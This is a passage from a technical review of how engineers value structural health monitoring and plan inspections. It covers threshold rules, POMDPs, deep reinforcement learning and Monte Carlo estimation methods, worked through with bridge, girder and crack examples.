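In Bismut and Straub's study, an inspection campaign cost 1 unit, inspecting each weld 0.1, a repair 0.3 and failure 3,000. The best rule they found was to inspect nine welds every seven years, with an extra campaign if the annual failure probability exceeded 2%. Its expected life-cycle cost was 20.1, of which 13.0 was the risk of failure, 6.3 was inspection and 0.8 was repair. Changing the 2% limit or the ranking exponent made little difference.

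Each simulated history took about 20 minutes of processor time, and the search used about 1,600 histories. Running them all on one processor would take roughly 22 days, though they can run in parallel.

If the model is right, the owner can achieve the cost found for a rule of this kind, apart from simulation error. But a rule of another kind might be cheaper, and the search would not reveal it. Bismut and Straub cite a comparison by Nielsen and Sørensen in which simple rules for single components came very close to the lowest possible cost. The evidence is less reassuring for whole structures, where Luque and Straub found that choosing a rule for each component separately can lead to much higher costs than planning for all of them together.

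A constant threshold also ignores the structure's age. Suppose the girder has ten years left and the 400 is spread evenly over them, so each year of leaving damage alone costs 40. With n years left and no further data to come, repair is worthwhile if 40n × p exceeds 50, so the repair threshold is 1.25/n. It is 0.125 with ten years left and 0.25 with five. In the last year it is 1.25, so the owner should not repair even a girder that is certainly damaged. An analyst can let the threshold rise with age, but each such refinement adds more numbers to search over.

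### Revising the rule as data arrive

A rule chosen at the start is the best on average over all the histories that might follow, but a different rule may be better once some of the history is known. Bismut and Straub therefore repeat the search for the best rule after each inspection, starting from the updated probabilities. If the calculations are exact, this cannot raise the expected cost, because the old rule is still one of the options.

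In their example, the first campaign took place in year 7 and found no cracks. The new search lengthened the interval from seven years to nine and raised the limit for extra campaigns from 2% to 3%. The expected remaining cost fell from 16.9 to 15.9. The size of this 6% reduction is uncertain because it is barely larger than the fitted surface's 5% standard error at its minimum in the original search.

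*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* reports a much larger gain from revising a warning threshold. At each step, the manager either keeps a bridge open or issues a warning and closes it. The threshold is the highest predicted probability of failure at which the bridge should stay open. It falls as the costs assigned to rebuilding and deaths rise relative to those of detours and delays.

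For a steel bascule bridge in Sweden with a cracked truss member, a threshold fixed at the start gave an expected cost of €3.31 million, compared with €1.287 million for one revised at every step. The fixed threshold would also have delayed the warning from month 24 to month 50 or later. The analysis used actual readings from the next five openings in place of forecasts. No manager would have had those readings at the time, so hindsight may account for some of the €2 million difference.

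The same paper used real forecasts for a cable-stayed bridge in China. The method called for a warning about one cable in month 53, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable during the sixth year. It called for no warning about a healthy cable. Two cables are too few to show how often such a system would lead to a needless bridge closure.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

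Another approach keeps all possible policies but merges histories that leave the owner in the same position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models repeated decisions about something whose condition the decision-maker cannot see directly. It consists of the possible conditions, actions and readings, the costs, the discount factor, and two sets of probabilities. The transition probabilities describe how the condition changes from year to year under each action, and the observation probabilities are the likelihoods of the readings.

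"Markov" means that next year's condition depends only on this year's condition and action. This assumption can still hold for corrosion that speeds up with age if the analyst counts age or corrosion rate as part of the condition.

The owner's belief b is the list of current probabilities of all the conditions. After an action a and a new reading o, the updated belief in a condition s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × [sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] / P(o | b, a)

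The term in brackets is the predicted condition, which is then updated using the likelihood. For the girder left unrepaired after the first alarm, the predicted probability of damage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. The probability of damage and a second alarm is 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.459, and the probability of no damage and a second alarm is 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049. After a second alarm, the probability of damage is therefore 0.459/(0.459 + 0.049) = 0.90.

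The belief contains everything in the record of readings and repairs that matters for the future. Two owners with the same belief and the same number of years left should do the same thing, however different their records are. The analyst can therefore calculate the lowest achievable cost V once for each belief instead of once for each history:

V(b) = min over a of [cost this year + γ × sum over o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′)]

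This is the Bellman equation. The cost this year includes the expected loss from leaving damage unrepaired. The sum is a preposterior analysis of next year's reading, and V(b′) contains the analyses for all later years.

A shortened version of the girder problem shows how the equation works. The girder has ten years left, and each year of unrepaired damage costs 40. The owner can repair now for 50, or wait a year, take one more reading and then make a final decision. The example leaves out new cracks and discounting to keep the arithmetic short.

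Suppose the probability of damage is 0.20. On present knowledge alone, the owner should repair, because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.125 and leaving the girder alone permanently would have an expected cost of 80. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.20 × 40 = 8 in the first year. With probability 0.26, an alarm then leads to a repair, which adds 0.26 × 50 = 13. With probability 0.02, the girder is damaged but no alarm sounds, which adds 0.02 × 360 = 7.2 over the remaining nine years. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 28.2, much less than the 50 for an immediate repair.

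Waiting is the better choice up to a probability of 0.39. The limit depends on how good next year's reading will be:

| Reading expected next year | Repair now if the probability of damage exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 |
| Alarm with 70% detection and 30% false alarms | 0.21 |
| Alarm with 90% detection and 10% false alarms | 0.39 |
| Perfect | 0.56 |

Better sensors thus allow the owner to tolerate more suspicion before repairing, because they can expect to find out soon whether it is justified.

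### Accuracy and cost of the solution

The probability of damage can take any value between 0 and 1, so the analyst cannot solve the Bellman equation separately for each belief. However, the expected cost of a given plan is a straight line in the probability of damage, and V is the lowest of these lines at each point. Ramsey's graph shows the case of a single decision, with one line for leaving the girder alone and a flat one for repair. The number of lines grows very quickly with more years and readings.

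Modern solvers, known as point-based algorithms, keep only the lines that matter at beliefs likely to arise for the structure. Several also calculate a lower bound on the cost of any policy, which threshold searches do not. The gap between this bound and the cost of the best policy found is the most that a better policy could save.

According to Andriotis and colleagues, these solvers find nearly optimal policies for problems with thousands of conditions, provided there are far fewer actions and readings. Bismut and Straub point out that a large structure can easily have 10^100 combinations of component conditions, which is far too many for these solvers.

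The guarantee also applies only to the model. The bridge-warning paper objects that most POMDP studies treat the transition and observation probabilities as known and fixed, and that managers may find the resulting policy hard to interpret and apply. But if the model is right, the policy never needs revising, because it already specifies an action for every belief the data could produce.

*Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (Zhang, Castro and Gamiz, 2026) estimates the probabilities from data before solving the problem. Its example is a machine with a bearing whose condition is known and a gear that gives only noisy signals. Wear in the bearing makes the gear deteriorate faster. With probabilities estimated from 200 simulated records of 50 periods each, the calculated life-cycle cost was 976.74, which is 2.75% above the 950.59 calculated with the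 true probabilities. Few bridge owners have anything like that many records of components that ran to failure.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the POMDP policy with threshold rules in 64 versions of a similar problem. One rule replaced the hidden component at a fixed failure probability but planned the visible component's replacements year by year. It cost between 0.4% and 3.7% more than the POMDP policy. Fixed thresholds for both components cost between 1.3% and 5.7% more. The paper's figures for a third rule, which ignores the link between the components, are inconsistent with one another, so the cost of that simplification is unclear.

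More accurate signals raised the failure probability at which the hidden component should be replaced, as in the girder example. When the visible component was badly worn, replacing both became worthwhile at a lower probability of failure in the hidden one, partly because replacing them together requires only one set-up.

### Deep reinforcement learning for many components

When a structure has too many components for a POMDP solver, the analyst can train a neural network to choose the actions. Deep reinforcement learning does this by trial and error on simulated lifetimes. In a common version, called actor-critic, one network (the actor) maps beliefs to actions and another (the critic) estimates the remaining cost. Training repeats four steps:

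1. The computer simulates some years of the structure's life, with the actor choosing repairs and inspections from the current belief.
2. It records the costs that follow.
3. It adjusts the critic so that its estimates come closer to those costs.
4. It adjusts the actor so that actions that turned out cheaper than the critic's estimate become more likely.

The method can handle large structures because the actor does not need a separate output for every combination of actions. If the choice for each of 22 components is to repair or wait, there are about 4.2 million combinations, but a network that chooses separately for each component needs only 44 outputs. Andriotis and colleagues report that such networks have learned detailed inspection and repair policies for systems with many components and an extremely large number of possible conditions.

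An analyst who trains a network loses any guarantee that the policy is optimal or close to it. Training may settle on a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different one would be much cheaper. It also takes a great many simulated lifetimes, and different random starts can produce different policies. The analyst can estimate the trained policy's cost on new simulated histories, but this does not show how much cheaper the best policy would be. The trained policy should at least cost less than a well-tuned threshold rule on the same histories.

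Engineers must also be able to justify closing a bridge or leaving a crack alone. The bridge-warning paper criticises deep reinforcement learning as hard to interpret and lacking a rigorous treatment of uncertainty. In a 2024 position paper, Kamariotis and colleagues say that any policy, whichever method produces it, must be interpretable, be safe and meet operational constraints before owners can use it on real structures.

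### The value of information and the value of monitoring

Andriotis and colleagues used POMDPs to value data over a structure's lifetime. Their value of information compares the best policy that uses the data with the best policy for an owner who never inspects. Their value of structural health monitoring compares the best policy under permanent monitoring with the best policy for an owner who can pay for an inspection whenever it seems worthwhile. Both values exclude the price of the monitoring system, so the second is the most that an owner who already has access to inspections should pay for it.

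The value of information cannot be negative if both policies are optimal, but the value of monitoring can be, because in this comparison the sensors replace the inspections and may be less accurate. If the two are equally accurate, the value of monitoring cannot be negative either, since the owner with sensors gets equally good information free every year, while the other owner has to pay for it. Kamariotis and colleagues avoid negative values in their bridge study by letting the owner with sensors keep the inspections.

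The first test case was a system of three components, each in good, worn or bad condition. Inspecting a component cost 1 unit, and repairing it cost 12 to 30, depending on its condition. The discount factor was 0.95, and the system had no fixed end of life. Andriotis and colleagues varied the probability that a reading showed the true condition, using the same accuracy for inspections and sensors.

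Permanent monitoring was worth about 3% of the life-cycle cost with optional inspections when readings were right half the time, and about 11% when they were always right. Perfect monitoring was worth about 25% of the cost of managing the system without any data. Well-timed perfect inspections alone reduced that cost by about 16%, so most of the benefit of perfect information was available without permanent sensors. Inspections were not worth paying for at accuracies below about 60%.

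The other case was a corroding concrete port deck. The model used four damage levels and 83 corrosion rates, which gave 14,009 possible conditions when tracked over time. The owner could do nothing, make a minor or major repair, or replace the deck. A visual inspection cost 4.5 units and identified the true damage level 63% of the time, or 80% at the worst level. A more accurate measurement cost 7.5 units and was right 80% to 90% of the time. The monitoring system provided the more accurate measurement at every step.

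| Solver | Cost with optional inspections | Cost with monitoring | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRTDP | 198.3 ± 1.0 | 181.1 ± 3.8 | 17.1 ± 4.9 |
| SARSOP | 198.5 ± 2.5 | 184.4 ± 2.2 | 14.1 ± 4.7 |
| Perseus | 199.0 ± 2.8 | 183.0 ± 2.2 | 16.0 ± 5.0 |

The value of monitoring is 7% to 9% of the cost with optional inspections. It is the difference between that cost and the cost with monitoring. The 95% confidence margins are about 2% or less for each cost, but about 30% for the difference. Andriotis and colleagues add the two costs' margins to get the margin for the difference, which is cautious. If the errors are independent, FRTDP's margin for the difference falls from 4.9 to 4.0.

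In the simulated lifetimes shown, monitoring also changed the pattern of repairs. The owner with optional inspections relied mostly on minor repairs. The owner with monitoring waited until expensive damage was likely, started with major repairs and then made minor ones. Both owners stopped repairing the deck and taking measurements near the end of its planned life, when little was left to protect.

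### How a poor policy distorts the value

The analyst obtains the lifetime value of monitoring by subtracting one optimised cost from another, and neither optimisation is likely to be perfect. If the policy found for the reference case costs e₀ more than the best one, and the policy found for the monitored case costs e₁ more, then

calculated value = true value + e₀ − e₁

Suppose the lowest possible costs are 100 without monitoring and 93 with it, so the true value of monitoring is 7. If the policy used without monitoring is 3% too expensive, the calculated value rises to 10. If instead the policy used with monitoring is 3% too expensive, the calculated value falls to 4.2, and at 8% it becomes slightly negative. Errors of this size are realistic, because the threshold rules that Zhang and colleagues tested cost up to 5.7% more than the best policy.

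The direction of the error depends partly on which case is harder to solve. For the port deck, the reference case was harder because the owner had ten combinations of repair and inspection to consider instead of four. One solver needed about 24 hours for it and about five minutes for the monitored case. Stopping both calculations early could therefore overstate the value of monitoring. In the framework of Kamariotis and colleagues, the monitored case typically takes much more computation, so stopping it early would understate the value.

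A bad enough decision rule can make a useful monitoring system appear to have negative value. Suppose the owner repairs the girder every time the alarm sounds during its last ten years, again assuming that no new cracks form. A sound girder is then repaired needlessly once on average, at a cost of 50. When damaged girders are included, the average cost is 55, compared with 40 without monitoring, so the alarm appears to be worth −15. An owner who acted only on the first reading would have an expected cost of 13, so the alarm is worth at least 27.

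Andriotis and colleagues found a milder case in which better data raised the cost, using rules based only on the latest reading instead of the full belief. In their three-component system, the best such rule was to repair a component whenever it appeared to be in the worst condition. Increasing the accuracy of the readings from 96% to 100% raised the life-cycle cost from 665.09 to 665.94, a small increase but larger than the simulation error. Mistaken readings may sometimes have triggered useful early repairs that the rule would otherwise have ruled out.

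This is consistent with the theorem that data cannot have negative value, because the theorem assumes that an owner with better data can still act as if they had worse data. Here the owner could only do that by adding random errors to the perfect readings, which the rule did not allow. The analyst can prevent negative values by giving the monitored owner the option to ignore the monitoring data and follow the reference policy.

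When a solver gives both an achievable cost and a lower limit on the best cost, with and without monitoring, the analyst can also bound the value of monitoring. Suppose the best cost lies between 98 and 100 without monitoring and between 90 and 93 with it. The value is then at least 98 − 93 = 5 and at most 100 − 90 = 10. The owner should buy a system that costs less than 5, refuse one that costs more than 10, and needs a more exact solution only for prices in between.

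## Computing the average over data not yet observed

The girder's alarm has only two possible readings, so the analyst can average over them by hand. A system that records several natural frequencies a day for decades has too many possible data sets to list. Analysts therefore simulate a random sample of them and use the sample average as an estimate, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling.

### The sampling loop

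For a single repair decision, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a true condition at random from the prior.
2. Draw the data that the sensors might produce in that condition, using the likelihood.
3. Set the true condition aside and update the probabilities from the data alone.
4. Calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the cheapest.
5. Record that cost, then repeat from step 1.
6. After many repetitions, average the recorded costs and subtract the result from the expected cost without data.

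Suppose the sensor on the girder reports a frequency instead of an alarm. On the first pass, the computer draws a sound girder and a reading of 3.95 hertz. The updated probability of damage is 0.02, so the owner leaves the girder alone, at an expected cost of 8.4. On the second pass, the computer draws a damaged girder and a reading of 3.84 hertz. The updated probability is 0.44, so the owner repairs the girder at a cost of 50. Over many passes, the average cost approaches 12.9, which gives the value of 27.1 found earlier.

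Step 3 is essential because if the simulated owner could see the condition drawn in step 1, the loop would calculate the value of perfect information. Kamariotis and colleagues apply the same loop to the bridge's whole life. Each draw of the data covers all the sensor readings from that period, and they use a threshold rule to choose the actions.

### How many model runs it takes

Each pass contains three nested tasks. The innermost is to calculate the expected cost of one action given one data set. The next is to find the action with the lowest expected cost for that data set, and the outermost is to average that lowest cost over data sets. *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) studies the outermost task, to which its title refers.

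The innermost task takes a lot of computation because the updated probability of failure seldom has a formula. Friedli and colleagues estimate it by drawing 8,000 possible conditions that fit the simulated data and running a model of the structure for each. One hundred data sets then require 800,000 model runs, all for one of the two actions, because the other is a perfect repair that needs none. This is feasible because their crack-growth model is a short formula. With a bridge model that takes one minute per run, the same number of runs would take a year and a half on one processor. The true number of runs is higher because the algorithm that draws the conditions discards many of them.

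This design, with one sampling loop inside another, is called nested Monte Carlo, and its accuracy improves slowly. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many samples. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019) reports that halving the error of nested Monte Carlo typically takes 8 to 16 times as much computation, because both loops need more samples.

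An analyst can save work by needing fewer data sets or by needing fewer model runs for each one.

### Two formulas with different sampling errors

The analyst can turn the simulated data sets into a value with either of the two calculations used earlier for the alarm. Let C₀ be the expected cost without data. For each data set z, let M(z) be the expected cost of the best action, and let L(z) be the expected cost of keeping to the original plan. The two formulas are:

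- Average-cost formula: VoI = C₀ − average of M(z)
- Average-saving formula: VoI = average of [L(z) − M(z)]

The two estimates agree when the average covers all possible data. In a finite sample, the average of L(z) usually differs from C₀, so the estimates differ.

For the original girder alarm, C₀ is 40 and the true value is 27. We expect 18 alarms in 100 simulated readings, but suppose chance produces 25. The average of M(z) is then 16.2 instead of 13, so the average-cost formula gives 23.8. The average-saving formula gives 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, which is much further from 27. Each alarm changes the recorded cost by 45 but the recorded saving by 150, so an unrepresentative number of alarms causes a larger error in the second formula. The second formula therefore needs 11 times as many simulated readings to be equally accurate.

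If a repair cost 150 instead of 50, the ranking of the two formulas would reverse, because an alarm would change the recorded cost by 145 but save only 50. The average-cost formula generally does better when repairs are cheap, and the average-saving formula does better when repairs are so expensive that the data seldom justify one.

### Control variates

The analyst can do better than either formula by using a quantity whose true average is already known. In the sample with 25 alarms, the average of L(z) is 53.7, although its true average is 40. The excess of 13.7 shows that the sample contains too many bad readings, and the analyst can correct for it:

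VoI = C₀ − average of M(z) + k × [average of L(z) − C₀]

L(z) is called a control variate. Setting k = 0 gives the average-cost formula, and k = 1 gives the average-saving formula, which corrects far too much here. The best k is the covariance of L and M divided by the variance of L. For the girder, k is 0.231, and the estimate becomes 40 − 16.2 + 0.231 × 13.7 = 27.0.

The correction is perfect only because the alarm has two readings. In general, it multiplies the variance of the average-cost formula by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between L and M. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the variance by 81%, so the analyst would need about a fifth as many data sets.

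The analyst also has to estimate k from the simulated data, but estimating both k and the average from the same data biases the result. Friedli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample in two and using the k estimated from each half to compute the average over the other half.

### Stratified and importance sampling

Another approach is to choose the simulated data sets more carefully. Stratified sampling divides the possible values into slices and draws a fixed number from each. If the analyst divides the girder's possible frequencies into 100 equally likely slices and draws one reading from each, exactly 18 will set off the alarm. Latin hypercube sampling, the version that Friedli and colleagues use, does this separately for each uncertain quantity and combines the results at random. It works best when each quantity's effect on the outcome depends little on the values of the others.

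Importance sampling draws the data sets that contribute most to the average more often than they would occur, then weights each by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it. With the average-saving formula, only alarms produce a saving for the girder. The analyst could therefore draw only alarms and multiply each saving of 150 by a weight of 0.18, so that every draw would give exactly 27. To set this up, however, the analyst would already have to know which readings change the decision and how much each one saves.

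In practice, the analyst has to guess where to draw the data sets. Friedli and colleagues use 30 of their 100 data sets to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known points and estimates its own error. They use its predictions of the probability of failure to choose where to draw the other 70. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as each data set that matters still has some chance of being drawn, because the weights correct for how the analyst chose the data sets.

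### Results for a crack and a slope

Friedli and colleagues compare these methods in three examples. In each, failure costs 1,000,000 and the owner chooses between doing nothing and an action that removes all risk of failure.

The first example has an exact solution. A structure fails if a random load exceeds its resistance, which happens with probability 0.007, and the owner can measure the resistance almost exactly. The value of the measurement peaks at about 4,900 when a repair costs about 7,000. This is also the expected cost of failure, so the peak is again where repairing and not repairing have about the same expected cost. The average-cost formula was more accurate for cheap repairs and the average-saving formula for expensive ones.

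In the second example, a fatigue crack causes failure if it exceeds 50 millimetres within 800,000 load cycles, and the owner can measure it once, after 100,000 cycles. In the third, the owner of a clay slope 5 metres high can measure the soil's strength at a depth of 2 metres. The researchers repeated each calculation 100 times with 100 data sets. The table gives the standard deviation of the results, which shows how far a single calculation is likely to be off.

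| Example and cost of action | Approximate value | Average saving | Average cost | Control variate, split sample | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack, 10,000 | 5,800 | 2,722 | 377 | 551 | 217 |
| Crack, 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,821 | 1,726 | 1,427 | 275 |
| Slope, 200,000 | 80,000 | 19,634 | 9,118 | 4,764 | 6,820 |
| Slope, 900,000 | 1,200 | 1,028 | 26,392 | 919 | 632 |

The importance sampling column is for a version that chooses between the two formulas according to the estimated k. For the crack with the expensive repair, importance sampling with the average-saving formula had an even lower standard deviation, 188. Plain sampling with the same formula would need about 9,400 data sets to match that.

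In the first row, a repair costs 10,000, so the recorded cost cannot exceed 10,000. But a measurement that makes failure almost certain saves nearly 990,000, and a sample of 100 may contain one such measurement, several or none, so the average saving can vary widely between samples. In the last row, the average-cost formula is the inaccurate one. The value, about 1,200, is the difference between two numbers near 146,000, so the formula's typical error is more than 20 times the value.

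Friedli and colleagues conclude that relying on either formula alone is a mistake. Much of the literature, including earlier work by Straub and by Kamariotis and colleagues, uses only the average-cost formula. Friedli and colleagues recommend the control variate with a split sample as the default. They suggest Latin hypercube sampling when there are few uncertain quantities, and importance sampling when rare data drive the decision and the analyst can find a good way to draw them. In the load example, Latin hypercube sampling was hardly better than plain sampling when there were five uncertain quantities instead of one. Importance sampling reduced the error from 398 to 122 when a repair cost 250,000.

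The default is safe but imprecise. For the crack with the cheap repair, it did worse than the plain average-cost formula, probably because 50 data sets are too few to estimate k well. With the expensive repair, its standard deviation was larger than the value being estimated, so an owner could not rely on a single calculation to decide whether to buy a measurement costing 500. Reusing the same data for k reduced the standard deviation to 684, but the average estimate was only 541, about half the true value.

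### Why noisy costs inflate the value

So far, the only error has come from the choice of data sets. Friedli and colleagues assume that, for each data set, the analyst knows the expected cost of every action almost exactly. If these costs are themselves rough estimates, choosing the lowest introduces a bias, because an action may look cheapest only through a lucky error. In symbols, with Ĉ(a) as an unbiased estimate of the cost of action a:

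average of [min over a of Ĉ(a)] ≤ min over a of [average of Ĉ(a)]

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The calculated cost with monitoring is too low on average, so the value of information comes out too high.

The second supplier's cheaper alarm, which was worth nothing to the owner, shows the size of the effect. Even after it sounds, leaving the girder alone has an expected cost of 48.8, just below the 50 for a repair. Suppose the analyst estimates each probability of damage from 100 simulated girders that fit the reading. After an alarm, the estimated cost of leaving the girder alone then varies around 48.8 with a standard deviation of 13. The computer records the lower of this estimate and the cost of a repair, so it replaces an estimate of 60 with 50 but keeps an estimate of 40. Because this limits only the high errors, the worthless alarm appears to be worth 2.2 on average.

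The analyst needs more simulated girders per reading. With 10,000, the apparent value falls to 0.05. Simulating more alarms and silences would not help, since the same bias affects each one. Another remedy is to choose the action with one set of simulated girders and estimate its cost with a fresh set. The fresh estimate is unbiased for the chosen action, but the choice is sometimes wrong, so this method underestimates the value and gives −1.0 for the worthless alarm. On average, the true value lies between the two results, and a wide gap suggests that the inner loop is too small.

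Friedli and colleagues remark that centred noise in their failure probabilities, meaning errors that average zero, would make their estimates more variable but not biased. This is true for the cost of a fixed action, but after the analyst takes the minimum over actions, it holds only if the noise never changes which action looks cheapest. The bias is probably small in their examples because they use thousands of simulated conditions per data set. It could be serious for an analyst who can run a bridge model only a hundred times.

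The expected cost without data is also a minimum over estimated costs, so noise in those estimates biases the value of information downward. Goda (2016), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, therefore concludes that the direction of the total bias is uncertain in general. In practice, the upward bias is likely to be larger, because the analyst calculates the cost without data only once and can use many samples for it. Friedli and colleagues use a million.

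*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that no method that simply inserts imperfect inner estimates into the outer average can be unbiased for every problem. Analysts can still estimate or remove the bias. *Simulation sample sizes for Monte Carlo partial EVPI calculations* (Oakley, Brennan and Tappenden, 2010) gives an algorithm that estimates the bias and helps analysts choose the sample sizes.

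Goda's multilevel method reduces the work needed to compute this average. The analyst starts with a rough estimate that uses very few inner samples, then adds a series of corrections. Each correction is the difference between the result from a batch of inner samples and the average of the results from its two halves. If the same action is best in both halves, the correction is zero, so most corrections are small and the analyst needs only a few with large batches. Hironaka and colleagues extended the method to imperfect data, such as sensor readings. Under their assumptions, halving the error takes only four times the work.

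### Rare failures

Structural failures are rare, so plain sampling is wasteful. In the earlier example of a fatigue crack, a sample of 10,000 simulated components will often contain no failures in the first five years, yet failures that early are the most expensive.

Straub addresses this in two steps. The first is to use the same simulated components for every data set. The analyst runs the crack model once for each component and notes whether and when it fails. For any measurement z, the updated probability of failure is then a weighted average:

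P(failure | z) ≈ (sum of P(z | component) over the components that fail) / (sum of P(z | component) over all components)

A new measurement changes only the weights, which take almost no time to calculate. The number of model runs no longer depends on the number of data sets, so the nested loop's 800,000 runs could shrink to 10,000.

The second step is importance sampling of the components. Straub looks for the most likely combination of initial crack size and stress that leads to failure in each five-year period. He then draws components from five clusters, one around each of these four points and one around the most typical component, and weights them to compensate. He repeated each calculation 20 times to estimate the value of measuring the crack in year 5, or in years 0 and 5:

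| Method | Model runs | One measurement (standard deviation) | Two measurements (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1,447 (264) | 1,624 (246) |
| Importance sampling | 1,000 | 1,443 (124) | 1,636 (49) |
| Importance sampling | 100 | 1,586 (385) | 1,721 (404) |

Straub estimates that importance sampling needs about 50 times fewer model runs for the same accuracy. The averages in the last row are higher than those above them, as expected from the bias that noisy costs cause, but with 20 repetitions the difference could be due to chance.

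The method has two limits that matter for monitoring. Straub notes that importance sampling becomes inefficient with many uncertain quantities, and suggests keeping only the most influential ones, usually fewer than ten. Reusing the components also works badly when the data are very informative. Hironaka and colleagues warn that almost all the weights may then be close to zero, so that the estimate depends on only a few components. A single crack measurement is unlikely to cause this, but years of daily frequency measurements could. Hironaka and colleagues suggest drawing new samples near the conditions that fit each data set, which requires some of the model runs that reuse had avoided.

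Analysts can also reuse failure samples to find out which quantity is worth measuring. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) compares a quantity's distribution among the simulated failures with its overall distribution. If a low material strength is five times as common among failures as it is overall, a structure with that strength is five times as likely to fail as an average one. When the choice is between doing nothing and a repair that practically eliminates the risk, this comparison is enough to calculate the value of knowing the strength exactly, without further model runs. An owner who already has a reliability analysis can therefore get an upper limit on the value of a proposed strength measurement with almost no extra work.

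### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the full model. The Gaussian process in the crack and slope examples is a surrogate, but it only guided the sampling, so its errors could not bias the result. If a surrogate instead replaces the structural model inside the loop, its errors affect the calculated value, and drawing more samples does not reduce them. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) warns that these errors are hard to separate from the uncertainty of the physical model and often bias the updated probabilities and reliability estimates. Errors near the repair threshold matter most, because a small error there is enough to change the action.

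Training the surrogate also takes time, which reduces the saving. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026), a study of fluid simulations, recommends reporting how many times a surrogate must be used to save as much time as its training took. Suppose a bridge model takes one minute per run, and a surrogate needs 500 training runs and an hour of fitting but then runs almost instantly. The surrogate saves time overall only after about 560 uses. In a nested loop with 800,000 runs, the training time is negligible. With Straub's importance sampling and 1,000 runs, the surrogate would save less than half the time and add its own error.

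### Regression methods from health economics

Health economists face the same calculation when they decide whether a clinical trial is worth its cost. They call the result the expected value of sample information. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, report that the burden of nested sampling had limited the method to a small number of published examples. They propose replacing the inner loop with a regression, which for a structure would work like this:

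1. Draw many possible conditions from the prior and calculate the cost of each action in each condition.
2. For each condition, simulate one set of sensor data and reduce it to one or a few summary numbers.
3. For each action, fit a curve that predicts the cost from the summary numbers.
4. For each simulated data set, read the predicted cost of every action from the curves and record the lowest.
5. Average the recorded costs and subtract the result from the expected cost without data.

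The curve works because the best prediction of cost from the data is the expected cost given the data, which is what the inner loop calculates. For the girder's alarm, the curve has only two points. The average cost of leaving the girder alone is about 200 over the simulated girders with an alarm and about 4.9 over those without one. The method doesn't require Bayes' rule, and it takes only one model run per action for each simulated condition.

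Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, compared regression with three other fast methods. One reweights existing samples by their likelihood, much as Straub does. Another assumes that beliefs follow bell curves, and the last runs the nested loop for only 50 data sets and extrapolates from them. The table gives the computing time in minutes:

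| Decision | Nested loop | Regression | Reweighting | Bell-curve approximation | 50 nested data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 60,480 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Chronic pain | 223,200 | 12 | 86 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Bowel cancer screening | Not feasible | 27 | 91 | 7 | 492 |

The nested loop needed 42 days of computing time for the chemotherapy decision and 155 for chronic pain. Where Heath and colleagues could run the nested loop, all four fast methods gave similar values to it. The extrapolation from 50 data sets was fastest for the first two decisions but slowest for the third, because it needs many runs of the underlying model and the cancer model used there is slow. This counts against using it with a detailed bridge model. Reweighting gave a wrong answer for the largest screening study, with 1,500 participants, because the likelihoods became too small. Straub's method could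 have the same problem with long monitoring records.

Regression depends on a good summary of the data. In the chronic pain example, summarising the patients' answers by their mean and variance gave wrong values, while a different pair of averages gave correct ones. An engineer must likewise choose how to summarise years of vibration records. The average frequency over the whole period, for example, could hide a sudden drop in the last month. Jackson, Welton and colleagues (2021) add that regression becomes impractical when the analyst wants to learn about many, highly correlated quantities. They also say that its error is hard to determine, whereas the error of a nested loop can be controlled.

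Rare failures also make the regression noisy, a problem that seldom arises in comparisons of common treatments. If one simulated girder in a hundred fails, at a cost of 4,000, and the others cost nothing, the curve has to fit a few extreme points. The analyst can reduce this noise by calculating the probability of failure for each simulated condition and using the expected cost, which is 400 for every damaged girder, instead of the simulated cost. The regression then averages only over the uncertain condition, not over whether a damaged girder happens to fail.

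## Calculated values for bridges and ships, and what they rest on

Assuming that the owner would otherwise manage the structure badly can increase the calculated value of monitoring, even with the same sensors. Ignoring the inspections that most structures already receive usually increases it in the same way.

### Monitoring compared with inspections

In 2021, Kamariotis and colleagues valued the sensors on their simulated two-span bridge against prior knowledge alone. In their 2022 framework, Kamariotis and colleagues instead compare inspections alone with inspections plus monitoring:

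Value of monitoring = E over X, I of [C(X, a₁)] − E over X, I, Z of [C(X, a₂)]

X stands for the condition of the structure over its life, I for the inspection results, Z for the sensor data and C for the life-cycle cost. The actions a₁ are best for an owner who has only inspection results, and the actions a₂ are best for an owner who also has sensor data. Each term needs its own preposterior analysis because the inspection results are also unknown at the start.

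The actions include the inspections, so an owner with sensors can choose to inspect less often, which can add to the value of monitoring. For the girder in the earlier examples, an inspection that was due anyway reduced the alarm's value from 27 to 11.25. Suppose the inspection costs 5 and the owner can cancel it. The expected cost is 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 with the inspection alone, 13 with the alarm alone and 11.25 + 5 = 16.25 with both. An owner with the alarm should therefore cancel the inspection, and the alarm is worth 27.5 − 13 = 14.5. This is 3.25 more than when the inspection could not be cancelled, because cancelling saves the fee of 5 but adds 1.75 in expected cost from damage that only the inspector would have found.

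### Four values for a two-span bridge

Kamariotis and colleagues applied this formula to their simulated bridge, which has scour at the middle pier and a planned life of 50 years. Failure costs €50 million, a repair €600,000 and an inspection €20,000. The discount rate is 2% a year.

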